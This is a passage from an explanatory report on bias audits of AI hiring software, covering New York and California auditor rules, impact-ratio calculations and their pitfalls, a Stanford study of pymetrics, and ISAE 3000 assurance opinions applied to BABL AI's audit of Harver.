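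| Working for the auditee | Banned during the audit | No separate rule | Limits on job-seeking and on using former employees | No specific rule |
| Rotation | None | At most 10 consecutive years | None | None |

Suppose a consultancy organises the hospital's applicant records in March and audits Larkfield in June. New York's rules would probably allow this, because the consultancy did not help develop, distribute or use the tool. AB 1405 might also allow it, unless the earlier work gave the consultancy a stake in the result or formed part of what it was auditing. A rule like the European one would disqualify the consultancy if the records were related to the audit. Adopting such a rule would be a large change for New York's auditors, some of whom make much of their money from preparation and advice.

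The European rule on rotation allows ten years with the same client, whereas Gujarat allowed three and still had unreliable reports. When the US Congress was preparing the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial markets regulator, testified in favour of compulsory rotation for company auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that Congress did not adopt it.

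The Digital Services Act also requires a platform to give its auditor all relevant data and access to its premises, answer the auditor's questions and not interfere with the work. New York places no such duty on vendors, which explains much of the trouble that Groves and colleagues heard about. AB 1405 does not require the auditee to open its records either, but the auditor must report any important gaps in what they could see.

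All four sets of rules let the auditee choose its auditor. None of them requires anyone to repeat a random sample of the auditor's work, as the engineers did in Gujarat.

### California's register

Under AB 1405, California's Government Operations Agency must open an online register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" in the state without registering. Applicants must list the Californian laws under which they carry out audits, any certifications they hold and the standards they apply, and must explain the basis for any claim that their methods are accurate. The agency does not have to test any of this, and the register must include a notice that the state does not endorse the auditors listed.

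The law also limits who can do the work. A firm may not audit anything that it materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the auditee. No individual may look for, negotiate or accept a job with the auditee while taking part in the audit. A former employee of the auditee who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit may not work on the audit for 12 months after leaving.

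An earlier draft of the law would have barred auditors from accepting employment with an auditee for 12 months after the audit, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). Under the final law, someone could finish an audit of Larkfield and apply for a job with its vendor days later. The ban on looking for a job during the audit will be difficult to enforce because both sides can wait until the audit ends.

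The auditor must give the auditee a report containing:

- the scope, objectives and results of the audit, with the documents needed to support the results
- where appropriate, measures that would reasonably address each deficiency
- whether the auditee followed its own safety standards, so far as the audit covers them
- the audit's limitations, including anything in scope that the auditor did not assess
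- a signed and dated statement that the audit met the law's requirements.

AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish the report. Its duty to suggest remedies is hard to reconcile with the view of some New York auditors that an independent auditor should not give advice. The ban on auditing one's own work partly resolves this tension. The firm can tell Larkfield's vendor to test for bias before each release, but if the firm then builds the test, it cannot audit it.

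Licensed accountants must register, but the law treats them as meeting its rules on independence and report contents if they follow their profession's standards and the report covers the required subject matter. If the agency finds that an accountant in good standing has broken the law, it must notify the state accountancy board, which investigates. For other auditors, the agency itself can investigate complaints, remove a firm from the register after giving it a chance to correct the problem, and refer the case to the Attorney General.

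### California's independent verification organisations

SB 813 gives the same agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for designating certain auditors as "independent verification organizations". The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest and is free from the control of the companies it assesses. A designated organisation may accept payment from those companies but may not let the payment or its amount depend on the result. Each year it must tell the agency and the legislature about any funding changes relevant to its independence.

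The law states that a company need not hire a designated organisation or undergo a covered AI audit to develop or use AI in California. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls the scheme voluntary in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

An obligation would have to come from another law. In July 2026 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reported that California had not yet enacted any requirement for independent AI audits. AB 1018, a bill then before the state Senate, would have required them for systems used in decisions with major consequences for people. Lawmakers had already dropped an audit requirement from a bill on biased health care software.

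### Would a bias audit be a "covered AI audit"?

Both Californian laws define a covered AI audit as an assessment of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company has put in place for an AI system and that are "necessary for compliance with state law". Some bias audits fit this definition better than others.

If a hospital in California asked an auditor only for Larkfield's impact ratios, the work would probably fall outside the definition, because the auditor would not be assessing the company's controls. The Northeastern University audit of pymetrics comes closer to meeting it, because the researchers examined the procedure pymetrics uses to avoid releasing biased models.

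Even then, someone would have to decide whether state law makes the procedure necessary. California prohibits discrimination in employment, and an auditor could argue that an employer cannot reliably obey that prohibition without testing its software. An employer could reply that the law lets employers decide how to avoid discrimination. The agency can issue regulations under AB 1405 and could use them to settle the question.

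The June 2026 draft of SB 813 had a clearer definition, which included any audit of whether an AI system complied with state law, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. That would have covered an audit for unlawful discrimination. The narrower wording matters because AB 1405's independence rules apply only to covered audits. A firm could audit software it had helped to build without breaking AB 1405 if the audit fell outside the definition.

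### Objections to registration

Registration could favour large firms. Every registered auditor must pay an annual fee, write up its procedures, keep records for ten years and assemble a team with all the expertise the audit needs. A big consultancy can spread that expense and work over many clients, while a university department might carry out only one audit every few years. If the Northeastern researchers did similar work in California after 2028, they might have to register first.

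These burdens look modest, however. The fee cannot exceed what the scheme reasonably costs to run, and AB 1405 imposes no examination or minimum size. The firm's description of itself is limited to 500 words. A competent auditor should already have procedures in writing, and may withhold trade secrets from the published version.

The treatment of accountants is a better reason to complain. The agency may adopt further standards of independence, and accountants who follow their profession's rules will automatically satisfy those too, while a small specialist in hiring software will have to follow whatever the agency adds. One argument for the exemption is that accountants, unlike most other AI auditors, already answer to a licensing board that can discipline them.

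Industry groups opposed AB 1405 for other reasons. The Business Software Alliance told the Senate Judiciary Committee that AI auditing lacked agreed standards, rules of professional conduct and sufficient resources. It was worried about laws requiring private companies to undergo audits. In a later letter, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations said that auditors should be certified professionals who face consequences for misconduct.

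Supporters drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts. TechEquity Action, a campaigning group, argued that a new field needs structure and standards to grow. Oakland Privacy, another group, expected a market for auditors to develop on its own but thought a register would help companies find qualified ones. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection read the industry letter as evidence that the main obstacle to compulsory audits was the lack of rules about who may carry them out.

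AB 1405's supporters have the better argument on professional conduct, since the bill supplies some of the rules that its opponents said were missing. It also provides a way to report misconduct and protects employees who use it. A group of industry associations called those protections unnecessary because existing law already covers whistleblowers. Some overlap is likely, but it seems worth accepting because an audit firm's staff are among the few people who would know that the firm had hidden a bad result.

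The software companies' complaint about technical standards is harder to answer. After the governor signed the laws, the Alliance told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that California should build on national and international standards instead of creating a separate system. OpenAI and Anthropic supported both laws, although they would prefer federal rules. SB 813 requires the agency to align its criteria with existing audit standards where practicable. But AB 1405 requires auditors to follow recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available", and there is still little agreement on how to carry out bias audits.

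## How bias is calculated

An auditor calculates bias in four steps: define the favourable outcome, find out which group each person belongs to, compare how often each group receives that outcome, and test whether chance could explain the difference. The arithmetic is simple, and most disputes are about the records used.

An audit of pymetrics, which screens job applicants with games, provides real figures for each step. Northeastern University examined the screening in 2020, and pymetrics now belongs to the hiring-software firm Harver. The audit firm BABL AI issued its report on the service under Local Law 144 in July 2025. pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment* contains that report and a short summary for employers. Harver calculated the figures itself from data on 2024 applicants. BABL AI interviewed Harver's staff, watched some of the procedures and inspected samples of the data.

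### Defining the favourable outcome

For a tool that selects people, the favourable outcome is selection. For one that only gives scores, New York City counts a score above the median. Within each group, the rates are:

selection rate = people selected ÷ people assessed

scoring rate = people above the median ÷ people scored

Even with a selection tool, someone has to decide what counts as selection. The pymetrics tool sorts applicants into three tiers: Do Not Recommend, Recommend and Highly Recommend. Harver counted applicants as selected if they scored above the 50th percentile on the model for the job, the default boundary for Recommend. Employers can change the boundaries. An employer who interviews only Highly Recommended applicants uses a stricter cut-off than the audited one, and its ratios could be quite different.

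The median causes the same problem for scoring tools. Suppose Larkfield scores 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and the hospital has time to interview the 200 people with the highest scores.

| Outcome | Men | Women | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score above the median | 520 of 1,000 | 480 of 1,000 | 0.92 |
| Score in the top 200 | 130 of 1,000 | 70 of 1,000 | 0.54 |

The hospital could publish a ratio of 0.92, even though women who applied were about half as likely as men to get an interview. Gerchick and colleagues call the median an unrealistic cut-off because employers set their own. They recommend that auditors also measure disparities across the whole range of scores. An auditor who knew the hospital's actual cut-off could also report the ratio at that score.

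### Finding out each person's group

Auditors normally rely on demographic information that applicants report themselves, and many applicants leave the questions blank. Others are never asked, because each employer decides whether pymetrics may collect the information. The totals in the Harver audit show how much of this information is missing.

| Information recorded | Applicants | Share of all 474,711 |
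|---|---|---|
| Sex | 283,256 | 60% |
| Race or ethnicity | 157,198 | 33% |
| Both | 143,534 | 30% |

The audit's ratios for race therefore describe a third of the people the tool assessed. Leaving out the other two thirds would matter little if their results were similar, but the published figures do not include a selection rate for them.

Missing answers can move a ratio across 0.8. For example, suppose Larkfield selects 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, so the ratio for women is 0.84. Another 30 applicants did not state their sex. If all 30 are women and Larkfield selected 9 of them, the true rate for women is 51 out of 130, or 0.39, and the ratio drops to 0.78. If Larkfield selected 18 of them, the ratio is 0.92.

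Gerchick and colleagues worked out how far missing answers could change the ratios in New York's published audits. If a group has *n* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and *x* applicants have no recorded group, the group's true selection rate must satisfy:

*s* ÷ (*n* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*)

The lower limit is the group's selection rate if everyone with a missing answer belongs to the group and the tool rejected them all. The upper limit is the rate if the tool selected them all instead. Dividing both limits by the most-selected group's reported rate gives a range for the impact ratio. For the women in the Larkfield example, the range is 0.65 to 1.11.

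Of the 116 audits the researchers examined, 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants. In several, the applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest. The researchers calculated that 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8 under the most extreme assumption about the applicants with missing data. When they instead assumed that these applicants were divided among the groups in the same proportions as the others, the figure was 28%.

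Each percentage is the share of ratios for which the published data cannot rule out adverse impact, not an estimate of how many tools have it. The extreme assumption is of little use when as much information is missing as in the Harver audit, where the ratio for Asian applicants could be anywhere from 0.14 to 1.57.

Auditors could easily narrow the range by publishing the selection rate of applicants whose group is unknown, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend. If the hospital reported that Larkfield had selected 9 of these 30 applicants, at most 9 selected women and 21 rejected women could be missing from the calculation. With the men's rate unchanged, the ratio would lie between 0.69 and 0.94.

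### Comparing the rates

These are the results for race and ethnicity in the Harver audit.

| Group | Applicants | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or African American | 16,908 | 0.590 | 1.000 |
| White | 63,086 | 0.571 | 0.967 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 15,030 | 0.542 | 0.918 |
| Asian | 58,958 | 0.539 | 0.914 |
| American Indian or Alaskan Native | 398 | 0.585 | not calculated |
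| Native Hawaiian or Other Pacific Islander | 378 | 0.542 | not calculated |
| Two or more races | 2,440 | 0.527 | not calculated |

Black applicants had the highest rate, so they are the reference group. The ratio for Asian applicants is 0.539 ÷ 0.590 = 0.914. The ratio for women compared with men is 0.992.

The last three groups have no ratio because the city lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The audit must still report their numbers and rates. This rule has a larger effect on combinations of sex and race, where Harver left out 6 of the 14 groups. One of the six, American Indian or Alaskan Native women, had the highest rate, 0.645. With these women as the reference group, the ratio for Asian men would fall from 0.921 to about 0.83. Men of two or more races, also left out, would have a ratio of 0.78, below the four-fifths threshold.

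A good reason not to use those women as the reference is that there were only 138 of them. With so few people, the usual margin of error puts their underlying rate between about 0.57 and 0.73, and the ratio for Asian men between about 0.74 and 0.95. If they were the reference, every other group's ratio would depend on a handful of decisions.

But a percentage is a poor way to identify groups that are too small for a reliable estimate. The audit covered 1,273 men of two or more races, enough to estimate their rate to within about three percentage points, yet they made up less than 2% of the total. At an employer with 200 applicants, a group of four people would reach 2% and stay in the calculation. A minimum number of people would work better.

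Auditors also disagree about which groups can serve as the reference. An impact ratio should never exceed 1, because it divides a group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group. But Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio above 1 in 54% of the audits. This can happen if an auditor considers a group too small to be the reference but still calculates a ratio for it. The American Indian or Alaskan Native women in the Harver audit would have a ratio of 1.11 under that approach.

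Most individual ratios in the New York audits were above 0.8, but 53% of the audits contained at least one below it. All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a group of non-white applicants had a rate less than four-fifths that of a white group. The rest showed no clear pattern.

An audit that compares fourteen groups has many more chances to produce a low ratio than one that compares two, especially if some of the groups are small. The low ratios are therefore not enough to conclude that half of the tools were biased.

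### Testing for chance

A common way to test for chance is the two-sample z-test. If two groups have selection rates *s*₁ and *s*₂ and contain *n*₁ and *n*₂ people, the auditor first calculates the rate for both groups together:

*p* = (*s*₁*n*₁ + *s*₂*n*₂) ÷ (*n*₁ + *n*₂)

The auditor then divides the gap between the rates by the amount of variation that chance would normally produce:

*z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) ÷ √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

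By convention, a gap is statistically significant if *z* is at least 1.96. If the tool treated both groups alike, a gap that large in either direction would occur about 5% of the time.

In the original Larkfield example, the tool selected 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The combined selection rate is 0.45 and *z* is 1.42, so the gap is not statistically significant. With ten times as many applicants and the same rates, *z* would be 4.5 and the gap would be significant.

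Very large samples have the opposite problem, because almost any gap becomes significant. In the Harver audit, men's and women's rates differed by half a percentage point, which few people would call important, yet *z* is about 2.6. Researchers therefore often require both a significant result and a ratio below 0.8 before they report adverse impact.

The summary for employers errs in the other direction by labeling any ratio between 0.9 and 1.0 "No Evidence of Bias". The ratio of 0.914 for Asian applicants falls in that band, but *z* for the gap between Asian and Black applicants is nearly 12, so chance is not a plausible explanation. It would be more accurate to describe the gap as real but smaller than the four-fifths rule is meant to catch.

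### Test data and pooled records

All these calculations assume the records reflect how an employer used the tool. Gerchick and colleagues found that 75% of the New York audit reports used historical data from real applicants and 16% used test data. They could not identify the source for the other 9%.

Some of the test data had no clear connection to the tool. One audit used a random number generator to produce applicants' scores. With enough random scores, the ratios will usually be close to 1, however biased the tool is. Another audit used data in which every group had exactly the same selection rate.

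Another problem arises when a vendor pools historical data from many employers and jobs. Readers of an audit on an employer's website often could not tell how much of the data, if any, came from that employer. The researchers could not identify the job in 62% of the audits. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had posted reports on HireVue's tools that contained many identical results. Pooling may explain this, but the researchers could not establish the cause.

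Pooling can conceal disparities that run in opposite directions. Suppose the hospital uses Larkfield to hire porters and payroll clerks.

| Job | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Lowest impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porter | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 (white applicants) |
| Payroll clerk | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 (Black applicants) |
| Both jobs pooled | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |

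Hiring for each job fails the four-fifths rule, but the pooled results show no disparity. The hospital's preference for Black porters does not help a Black applicant for the payroll job.

Pooling can also produce a disparity that exists in neither job. Suppose Larkfield selects 80% of applicants of each race for the porter's job and 20% for the clerk's job. If 150 white and 50 Black people apply to be porters, and 50 white and 150 Black people apply to be clerks, the pooled selection rates are 65% for white applicants and 35% for Black applicants. The pooled ratio is 0.54, although the ratio within each job is 1.

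### The Stanford study of pymetrics

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) used real decisions to measure the effect of pooling. The researchers, from Stanford and two other universities, obtained pymetrics' records of about 4.2 million applications, made by some 3.4 million people between December 2018 and December 2022 for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The contract allowed pymetrics to remove confidential information from the paper but not to change or block the findings.

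Each application had a score between 0 and 1. The researchers treated a score above 0.5 as a recommendation, as pymetrics had advised. They used only self-reported race and did not try to guess it for the 60% of applicants who had not reported it.

With all the records pooled, no racial group fell below the four-fifths threshold. The models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. Pymetrics staff had reported a similar result in an earlier paper.

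The researchers then separately examined each position with at least 30 applicants who had reported their race. They counted adverse impact only if a group's ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. They were testing hundreds of positions, and 5% of fair ones could fail a significance test by chance, so they also applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. This requires stronger evidence, so that no more than about 5% of the flagged positions should be false alarms. The correction reduced the number of positions with adverse impact against Black applicants from 136 to 82.

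| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with enough data to test | 772 | 883 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 82 (10.62%) | 47 (5.32%) |
| Applications to those positions | 39,986 (25.87%) | 115,317 (14.74%) |
| People who applied to at least one | 36,921 (30.70%) | 105,118 (18.53%) |
| Extra recommendations at the top group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

The third row shows that 25.87% of Black applicants' applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black applicants. This is not a rejection rate, because the models recommended many of those applications. The last row better indicates the size of the effect. If the models had recommended Black applicants for those positions as often as they recommended the most-selected group, another 11,513 of their applications would have succeeded, or 7.45% of the total.

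Some coverage reports shares of applications as shares of people. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), written by the researchers, gives 26% as the share of Black applicants who applied to such positions, but the paper's figure for people is 30.70%. HR Brew's *AI hiring tools may be more biased than we thought* repeats the mistake and describes the applicants as "discriminated against", a legal conclusion the study did not reach. HR Dive, another trade publication, correctly gives the figures as shares of applications.

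Combining race and sex revealed more. Of the applications from Black women, 43.84% went to positions with adverse impact against Black women.

The findings are surprising because pymetrics says it releases only models that pass the four-fifths rule. One possible explanation is that it tests each model on past players of its games, who may differ from later job applicants. In an interview with Smith (2026) in *Q&A*, Sarah Bana, who co-wrote the study, guesses that behaviour in the games acts as a stand-in for race. For instance, a game that measures appetite for risk may give different results for people who grew up poor. She also points out that pymetrics trains its models on employers' current staff, who may not be diverse. She acknowledges that the study has no evidence on causes.

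The researchers also had no independent measure of how well applicants would have done the job, and could not see whom employers hired or tell whether a less discriminatory model was available. The data is international. Only 16% of applicants are recorded as living in the United States, and more than half have no country recorded, so many of the positions may fall outside American employment law.

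### What the study means for the Harver audit

Black applicants had the highest selection rate among the racial groups in the Harver audit, but a lower rate than white, Hispanic or Asian applicants in the study. The study's records end in December 2022, and the audit's begin in January 2024. The models, the employers or the mix of jobs may have changed in between, so the study does not show that the audit was wrong.

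The audit is not evidence against the study either, because it gives a single rate for each group across all models, which is the method that concealed the disparities in the earlier records. Harver could settle the matter for 2024 by publishing the results for each position. It did not respond to a request for comment on the study, according to Lichtenberg's (2026) Fortune article, *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'*.

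Auditors who pool records are following New York's rules. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's worked example appears to merge data from different positions and employers. They want auditors to measure each position separately, which is the approach in the 1978 federal guidelines. The EEOC projected in its regulatory agenda that the withdrawal of those guidelines would take effect in January 2027, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. New York could still adopt the method in its own rules.

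Many positions attract too few applicants to be tested reliably on their own, and the study could test fewer than half of the 1,746 positions for adverse impact against Black applicants. Auditors could report both pooled and separate results, using the pooled figures only for positions with too few applicants to assess separately.

Even a position-by-position audit would miss the study's other main finding. People who applied to several employers were recommended for none of the positions more often than they would have been if the decisions for each position were independent. This was true for every number of applications. Of those who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none.

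The researchers looked for the same pattern in an earlier experiment, in which other economists had sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. The share of applicants rejected by every company matched what would be expected by chance. Because pymetrics reuses an applicant's game results for up to 330 days, a person who scores badly on one model is likely to score badly on similar ones. An impact ratio cannot detect this because it compares groups and does not track whether the same people are rejected repeatedly.

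### Why fairness measures conflict

The impact ratio does not account for whether applicants are suitable for the job, but two other common measures do. One measures whether the tool selects the same share of the suitable applicants in each group. The other measures whether the applicants it selects are equally likely to be suitable in every group. A tool usually cannot satisfy all three measures, though each sounds reasonable.

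Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for a nursing job, and 60 of the women and 40 of the men would do it well. Larkfield is equally accurate for both sexes, selecting 80% of the suitable applicants and 20% of the unsuitable ones in each group.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants selected | 48 of 60 (80%) | 32 of 40 (80%) |
| Unsuitable applicants selected | 8 of 40 (20%) | 12 of 60 (20%) |
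| Selection rate | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Share of selected applicants who are suitable | 86% | 73% |

The tool makes errors at the same rate for men and women, but the impact ratio for men is 0.79, just under the threshold. A recommendation is also more likely to be correct when the applicant is a woman.

The conflict follows from the arithmetic. Let *b* be the share of a group who are suitable, *t* the share of suitable people whom the tool selects, and *f* the share of unsuitable people whom it selects. Then:

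selection rate = *tb* + *f*(1 − *b*)

share of selected people who are suitable = *tb* ÷ [*tb* + *f*(1 − *b*)]

If *t* and *f* are the same for both groups but *b* differs, both results will normally differ between the groups. A perfect tool would remove the conflict between the two measures of accuracy, but not the difference in selection rates. It would select 60 women and 40 men, for a ratio of 0.67. To select equal numbers, the hospital would have to reject suitable women or accept unsuitable men.

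The argument over COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, was of this kind. ProPublica objected that Black defendants who did not reoffend were more likely than white ones to have been labelled high risk. The program's developer replied that a given score was about equally predictive for both groups. Both statements can be true if the two groups' recorded rates of reoffending differ.

The value of *b* is also open to dispute. If the hospital judges nurses by their supervisors' ratings, and the supervisors underrate men, fewer men will appear suitable than really are. A tool could then score well on both measures of accuracy while repeating the supervisors' bias.

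The impact ratio is practical because it needs no data on performance, and employers rarely learn how the people they rejected would have performed. In the interview with Smith, Bana advises employers to advance a random sample of applicants regardless of the algorithm's scores and see how they perform. The hospital would have to spend some time interviewing them, but it would get evidence on whether Larkfield's scores predict performance at all, and whether they do so equally well for different groups.

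### Tests that change only a name or group

An impact ratio compares different people, who may differ in many ways besides sex or race. In another kind of test, the tester changes only the name on an application, or another sign of the applicant's group, and sees whether the result changes. Researchers have long used this method on human recruiters. In the experiment with 83,000 applications, employers discriminated against applicants with distinctively Black names in 7% of positions, according to Bommasani and colleagues.

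The method suits language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because a tester can submit thousands of résumés cheaply and needs no records of real applicants. The tester also chooses the names, so no demographic data is missing. If everything else is kept the same, a consistent difference in the results must come from the change of name.

Comparing the scores of a single pair of CVs proves very little about bias. In July 2026, Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* reported tests of two AI recruitment platforms in which the same algorithm gave identical CVs different scores on different attempts. A tester who had changed the name between attempts could easily have mistaken that variation for bias.

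Submitting each résumé many times reduces the effect of random variation in the scores. Suppose Larkfield's score for the same résumé typically varies by 5 points from one attempt to the next. The difference between two single scores will then typically vary by about 7 points, so a 3-point gap between "Emily" and "Jamal" could easily be due to chance. If the tester submits each version 100 times and compares the averages, the difference will typically vary by only about 0.7 points, and a 3-point gap would be strong evidence that the name affects the score. The tester should also use many names and résumés, because a name can suggest age or social class as well as race.

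Name tests can also miss bias that an impact ratio would reveal. Models from pymetrics never receive an applicant's name, so changing it could not affect the score, but the Stanford study still found adverse impact for dozens of positions. Larkfield might ignore names but mark down career breaks, which would disadvantage women if they have taken more breaks than men. A thorough auditor of a language model would therefore use both methods.

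A newer experiment tested whether models can form a bias they did not start with. *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* (Yildirim, 2026) describes how researchers at Princeton University and the University of Chicago had language models play a hiring game previously played by humans. The player assigns candidates from four invented ethnic groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki, to various jobs, and learns after each decision whether the hire succeeded. Every candidate is equally likely to succeed in any job.

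The human players had formed stereotypes from these chance results. For example, if a Tufa doctor did badly, the players were unlikely to hire another Tufa as a doctor. The language models were even more likely than the humans to develop such biases. Because the groups were invented, the models could not have picked up prejudices about them from their training data.

The game is much simpler than real recruitment, and many hiring tools do not learn from each decision. But if a tool does receive feedback on its past choices, the auditor would have to run the name test before release and again after the tool had been making decisions for some time.

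## What an auditor's opinion asserts

An auditor might conclude that the bias testing of Larkfield complies with the audit criteria "in all material respects". This means that the vendor tested its product in the way the criteria require and reported the results accurately. Someone applying for a nursing job could easily read it as a statement that Larkfield is fair, which is a broader claim than the auditor is making.

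The wording comes from the IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), a standard for assurance on anything other than past financial information, such as a sustainability report or a company's compliance with a law. The IAASB (International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board) writes standards for accountants, but other auditors may use this one if they follow ethical and quality-control rules at least as demanding as accountants' own. An accountancy firm without the technical knowledge to audit Larkfield could bring in a statistician, but would have to assess that person's competence and objectivity. The IAASB (2026) has amended its rules on outside experts, effective for engagements that begin on or after 15 December 2026.

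### Who runs the test

An auditor can reach an opinion about Larkfield in two ways. In a direct engagement, the auditor measures the tool's impact ratios and reports them. In an attestation engagement, the vendor measures them and the auditor checks the vendor's statement about them. Guidehouse's review of Meta's advertising figures resembled an attestation engagement, while the Northeastern University researchers ran their own tests on pymetrics' software.

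An auditor who only checks statements may not notice what the auditee has left out. ISAE 3000 therefore requires the auditor to ask for written confirmation that the auditee has supplied all the relevant information it knows about. If Larkfield's vendor had dropped a hospital with poor results from the data, it would have to lie in writing to hide this. The confirmation is never enough by itself, and it cannot replace other evidence that should be available.

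### Reasonable and limited assurance

ISAE 3000 has two levels of assurance, which differ in how much risk of a wrong conclusion the auditor accepts.

| | Reasonable assurance | Limited assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Risk that the auditor misses a serious error | Acceptably low | Higher, but low enough for the opinion to be worth having |
| Typical work | Examining the auditee's internal controls and seeking evidence beyond what staff say | Relying more on questions to staff and broad comparisons, with fewer items checked |
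| Form of the conclusion | In our opinion, the results comply with the criteria | Nothing we saw makes us believe that the results do not comply |

Auditors do not normally put a number on either level of assurance, so "reasonable" does not mean 95% certain. They test samples rather than checking everything, and much of their evidence is persuasive but not conclusive. They may also accept documents as genuine unless they have reason to doubt them.

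### Material misstatement

A misstatement is a difference between what the auditee reported and what it should have reported under the criteria. It can be deliberate or accidental, and it includes omissions. A misstatement is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of the people the report is for.

Suppose Larkfield's vendor reports an impact ratio of 0.91 for women when the records give 0.89. An auditor might consider that error immaterial. Reporting 0.81 instead of 0.79 is an error of the same size, but it puts the tool above the four-fifths threshold when it is actually below. ISAE 3000 lists crossing a threshold among the factors to consider when judging materiality.

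If the records give a ratio of 0.40 and the vendor reports 0.40, there is no misstatement. An auditor can therefore give a favourable opinion on accurately reported figures that show a large disparity.

When something is wrong, the auditor can choose between several forms of opinion.

| Opinion | When an auditor of Larkfield might give it |
|---|---|
| Unmodified | The vendor's testing and results meet the criteria |
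| Qualified | They meet the criteria except for one error, such as a wrong ratio for Asian applicants |
| Adverse | The vendor left out most rejected applicants, so none of the ratios is right |
| Disclaimer | The vendor deleted the records, so the auditor cannot reach a conclusion |

AI auditing has no widely adopted equivalent of these categories, according to Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*. They worry that even a simple pass or fail may be hard to interpret, because the industry has not settled what readers should do with the result. The European rules for Digital Services Act audits, however, define three possible outcomes.

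### The criterion audit

Lam and colleagues propose a procedure called the criterion audit, in which an independent auditor determines whether an AI system meets the requirements of a particular law or standard. All six authors worked for BABL AI, which sells these audits, and they acknowledge that they have a business interest in their wide adoption. An audit of Larkfield would follow these steps:

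1. The auditor scopes the work by using a questionnaire or interviews to learn what Larkfield does and whether the vendor has tested it for bias.
2. The vendor submits documents to show that it meets each criterion. The auditor reviews them, asks for more if necessary and forms an initial opinion.
3. The auditor verifies the evidence, for example by reading official correspondence or watching the vendor's staff repeat a calculation.
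4. The auditor reaches a final opinion on whether the vendor has met each criterion.
5. The auditor publishes a report with the results, the formal opinion and a summary of the work. The vendor may first check it for factual errors.
6. Larkfield receives a certificate stating whether it passed.

An audit's scope matters because Local Law 144 does not specify whether the audit should cover only the tool or the whole decision process around it, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out. An opinion on Larkfield's recommendations would not cover what the hospital's recruiters do with them.

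The criteria for New York cover disparate impact, governance and risk assessment, although the law requires only the first. Lam and colleagues argue that an auditor cannot judge whether the calculations are sound without knowing who at the company is responsible for managing bias and which risks the company has considered. In their example, a vendor's risk assessment shows that recruiters are much more likely to contact candidates on the first page of results. The auditor examining the impact ratios should then ask whether the vendor's definition of selection reflects this.

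BABL AI has used the method for New York audits since 2022. Its *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2023), an earlier report on the pymetrics games, calls the method the "Process Audit", which is arguably a clearer name. The firm has since applied it to other hiring products, including Gem's AI Ranking (*Summary of Bias Audit Results*, 2024). BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2026), on an AI interviewer sold by Eightfold, adds an "emphasis of matter" paragraph. Under ISAE 3000, such a paragraph draws attention to something fundamental without changing the opinion.

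BABL AI now offers direct engagements too. *How Do You Actually Conduct a Bias Audit?* (Brown, 2026) describes the current service, which usually takes five to eight weeks. Shea Brown, the firm's chief executive, co-authored the 2024 paper, which called for standardised public criteria and standardised accreditation for auditors. However, Brown describes the firm's own criteria and an internal programme for certifying its auditors. BABL AI prints its criteria in its reports, so readers can at least see what a client had to do to pass.

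### The letter to Harver

BABL AI's July 2025 report on the pymetrics games, reproduced in pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment*, opens with a two-page letter of assurance to Harver.

The letter's first sentence identifies the subject of the audit as Harver's "bias testing assertions and related documentary evidence". The audit was therefore an attestation engagement, though the letter does not use the term. Harver had done the testing itself in June 2025.

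BABL AI then says it aims to determine whether Harver's testing methods, controls and procedures satisfy the criteria, and to obtain reasonable assurance that Harver's statements, including the published results, contain no material misstatement. The opinion therefore covers both the accuracy of the impact ratios and the way Harver produced them.

The next lines limit the opinion to Local Law 144. BABL AI wrote the criteria for that law and audited the product as though the law applied to it, but took no position on whether it does.

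According to the letter, Harver had to make sure that its testing met the criteria and its documents were honest, and to provide the staff and evidence that BABL AI asked for. BABL AI was responsible for the opinion. It acknowledged that there are no generally accepted standards for auditing algorithms, so it worked to standards listed in its report.

One of these is ISAE 3000. BABL AI followed its guidelines on assurance reports "where applicable", which is a weaker claim than saying that the whole audit complied with the standard. An auditor may claim full compliance only after meeting all the standard's relevant requirements, and the IAASB warns that vague references to it may mislead readers. Brown now makes the stronger claim that BABL AI conducts its engagements under ISAE 3000.

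The letter then lists the main procedures. BABL AI's auditors:

- inspected documents from Harver and elsewhere
- interviewed employees about how Harver had obtained its disparate impact and risk assessment results
- watched some of the analysis
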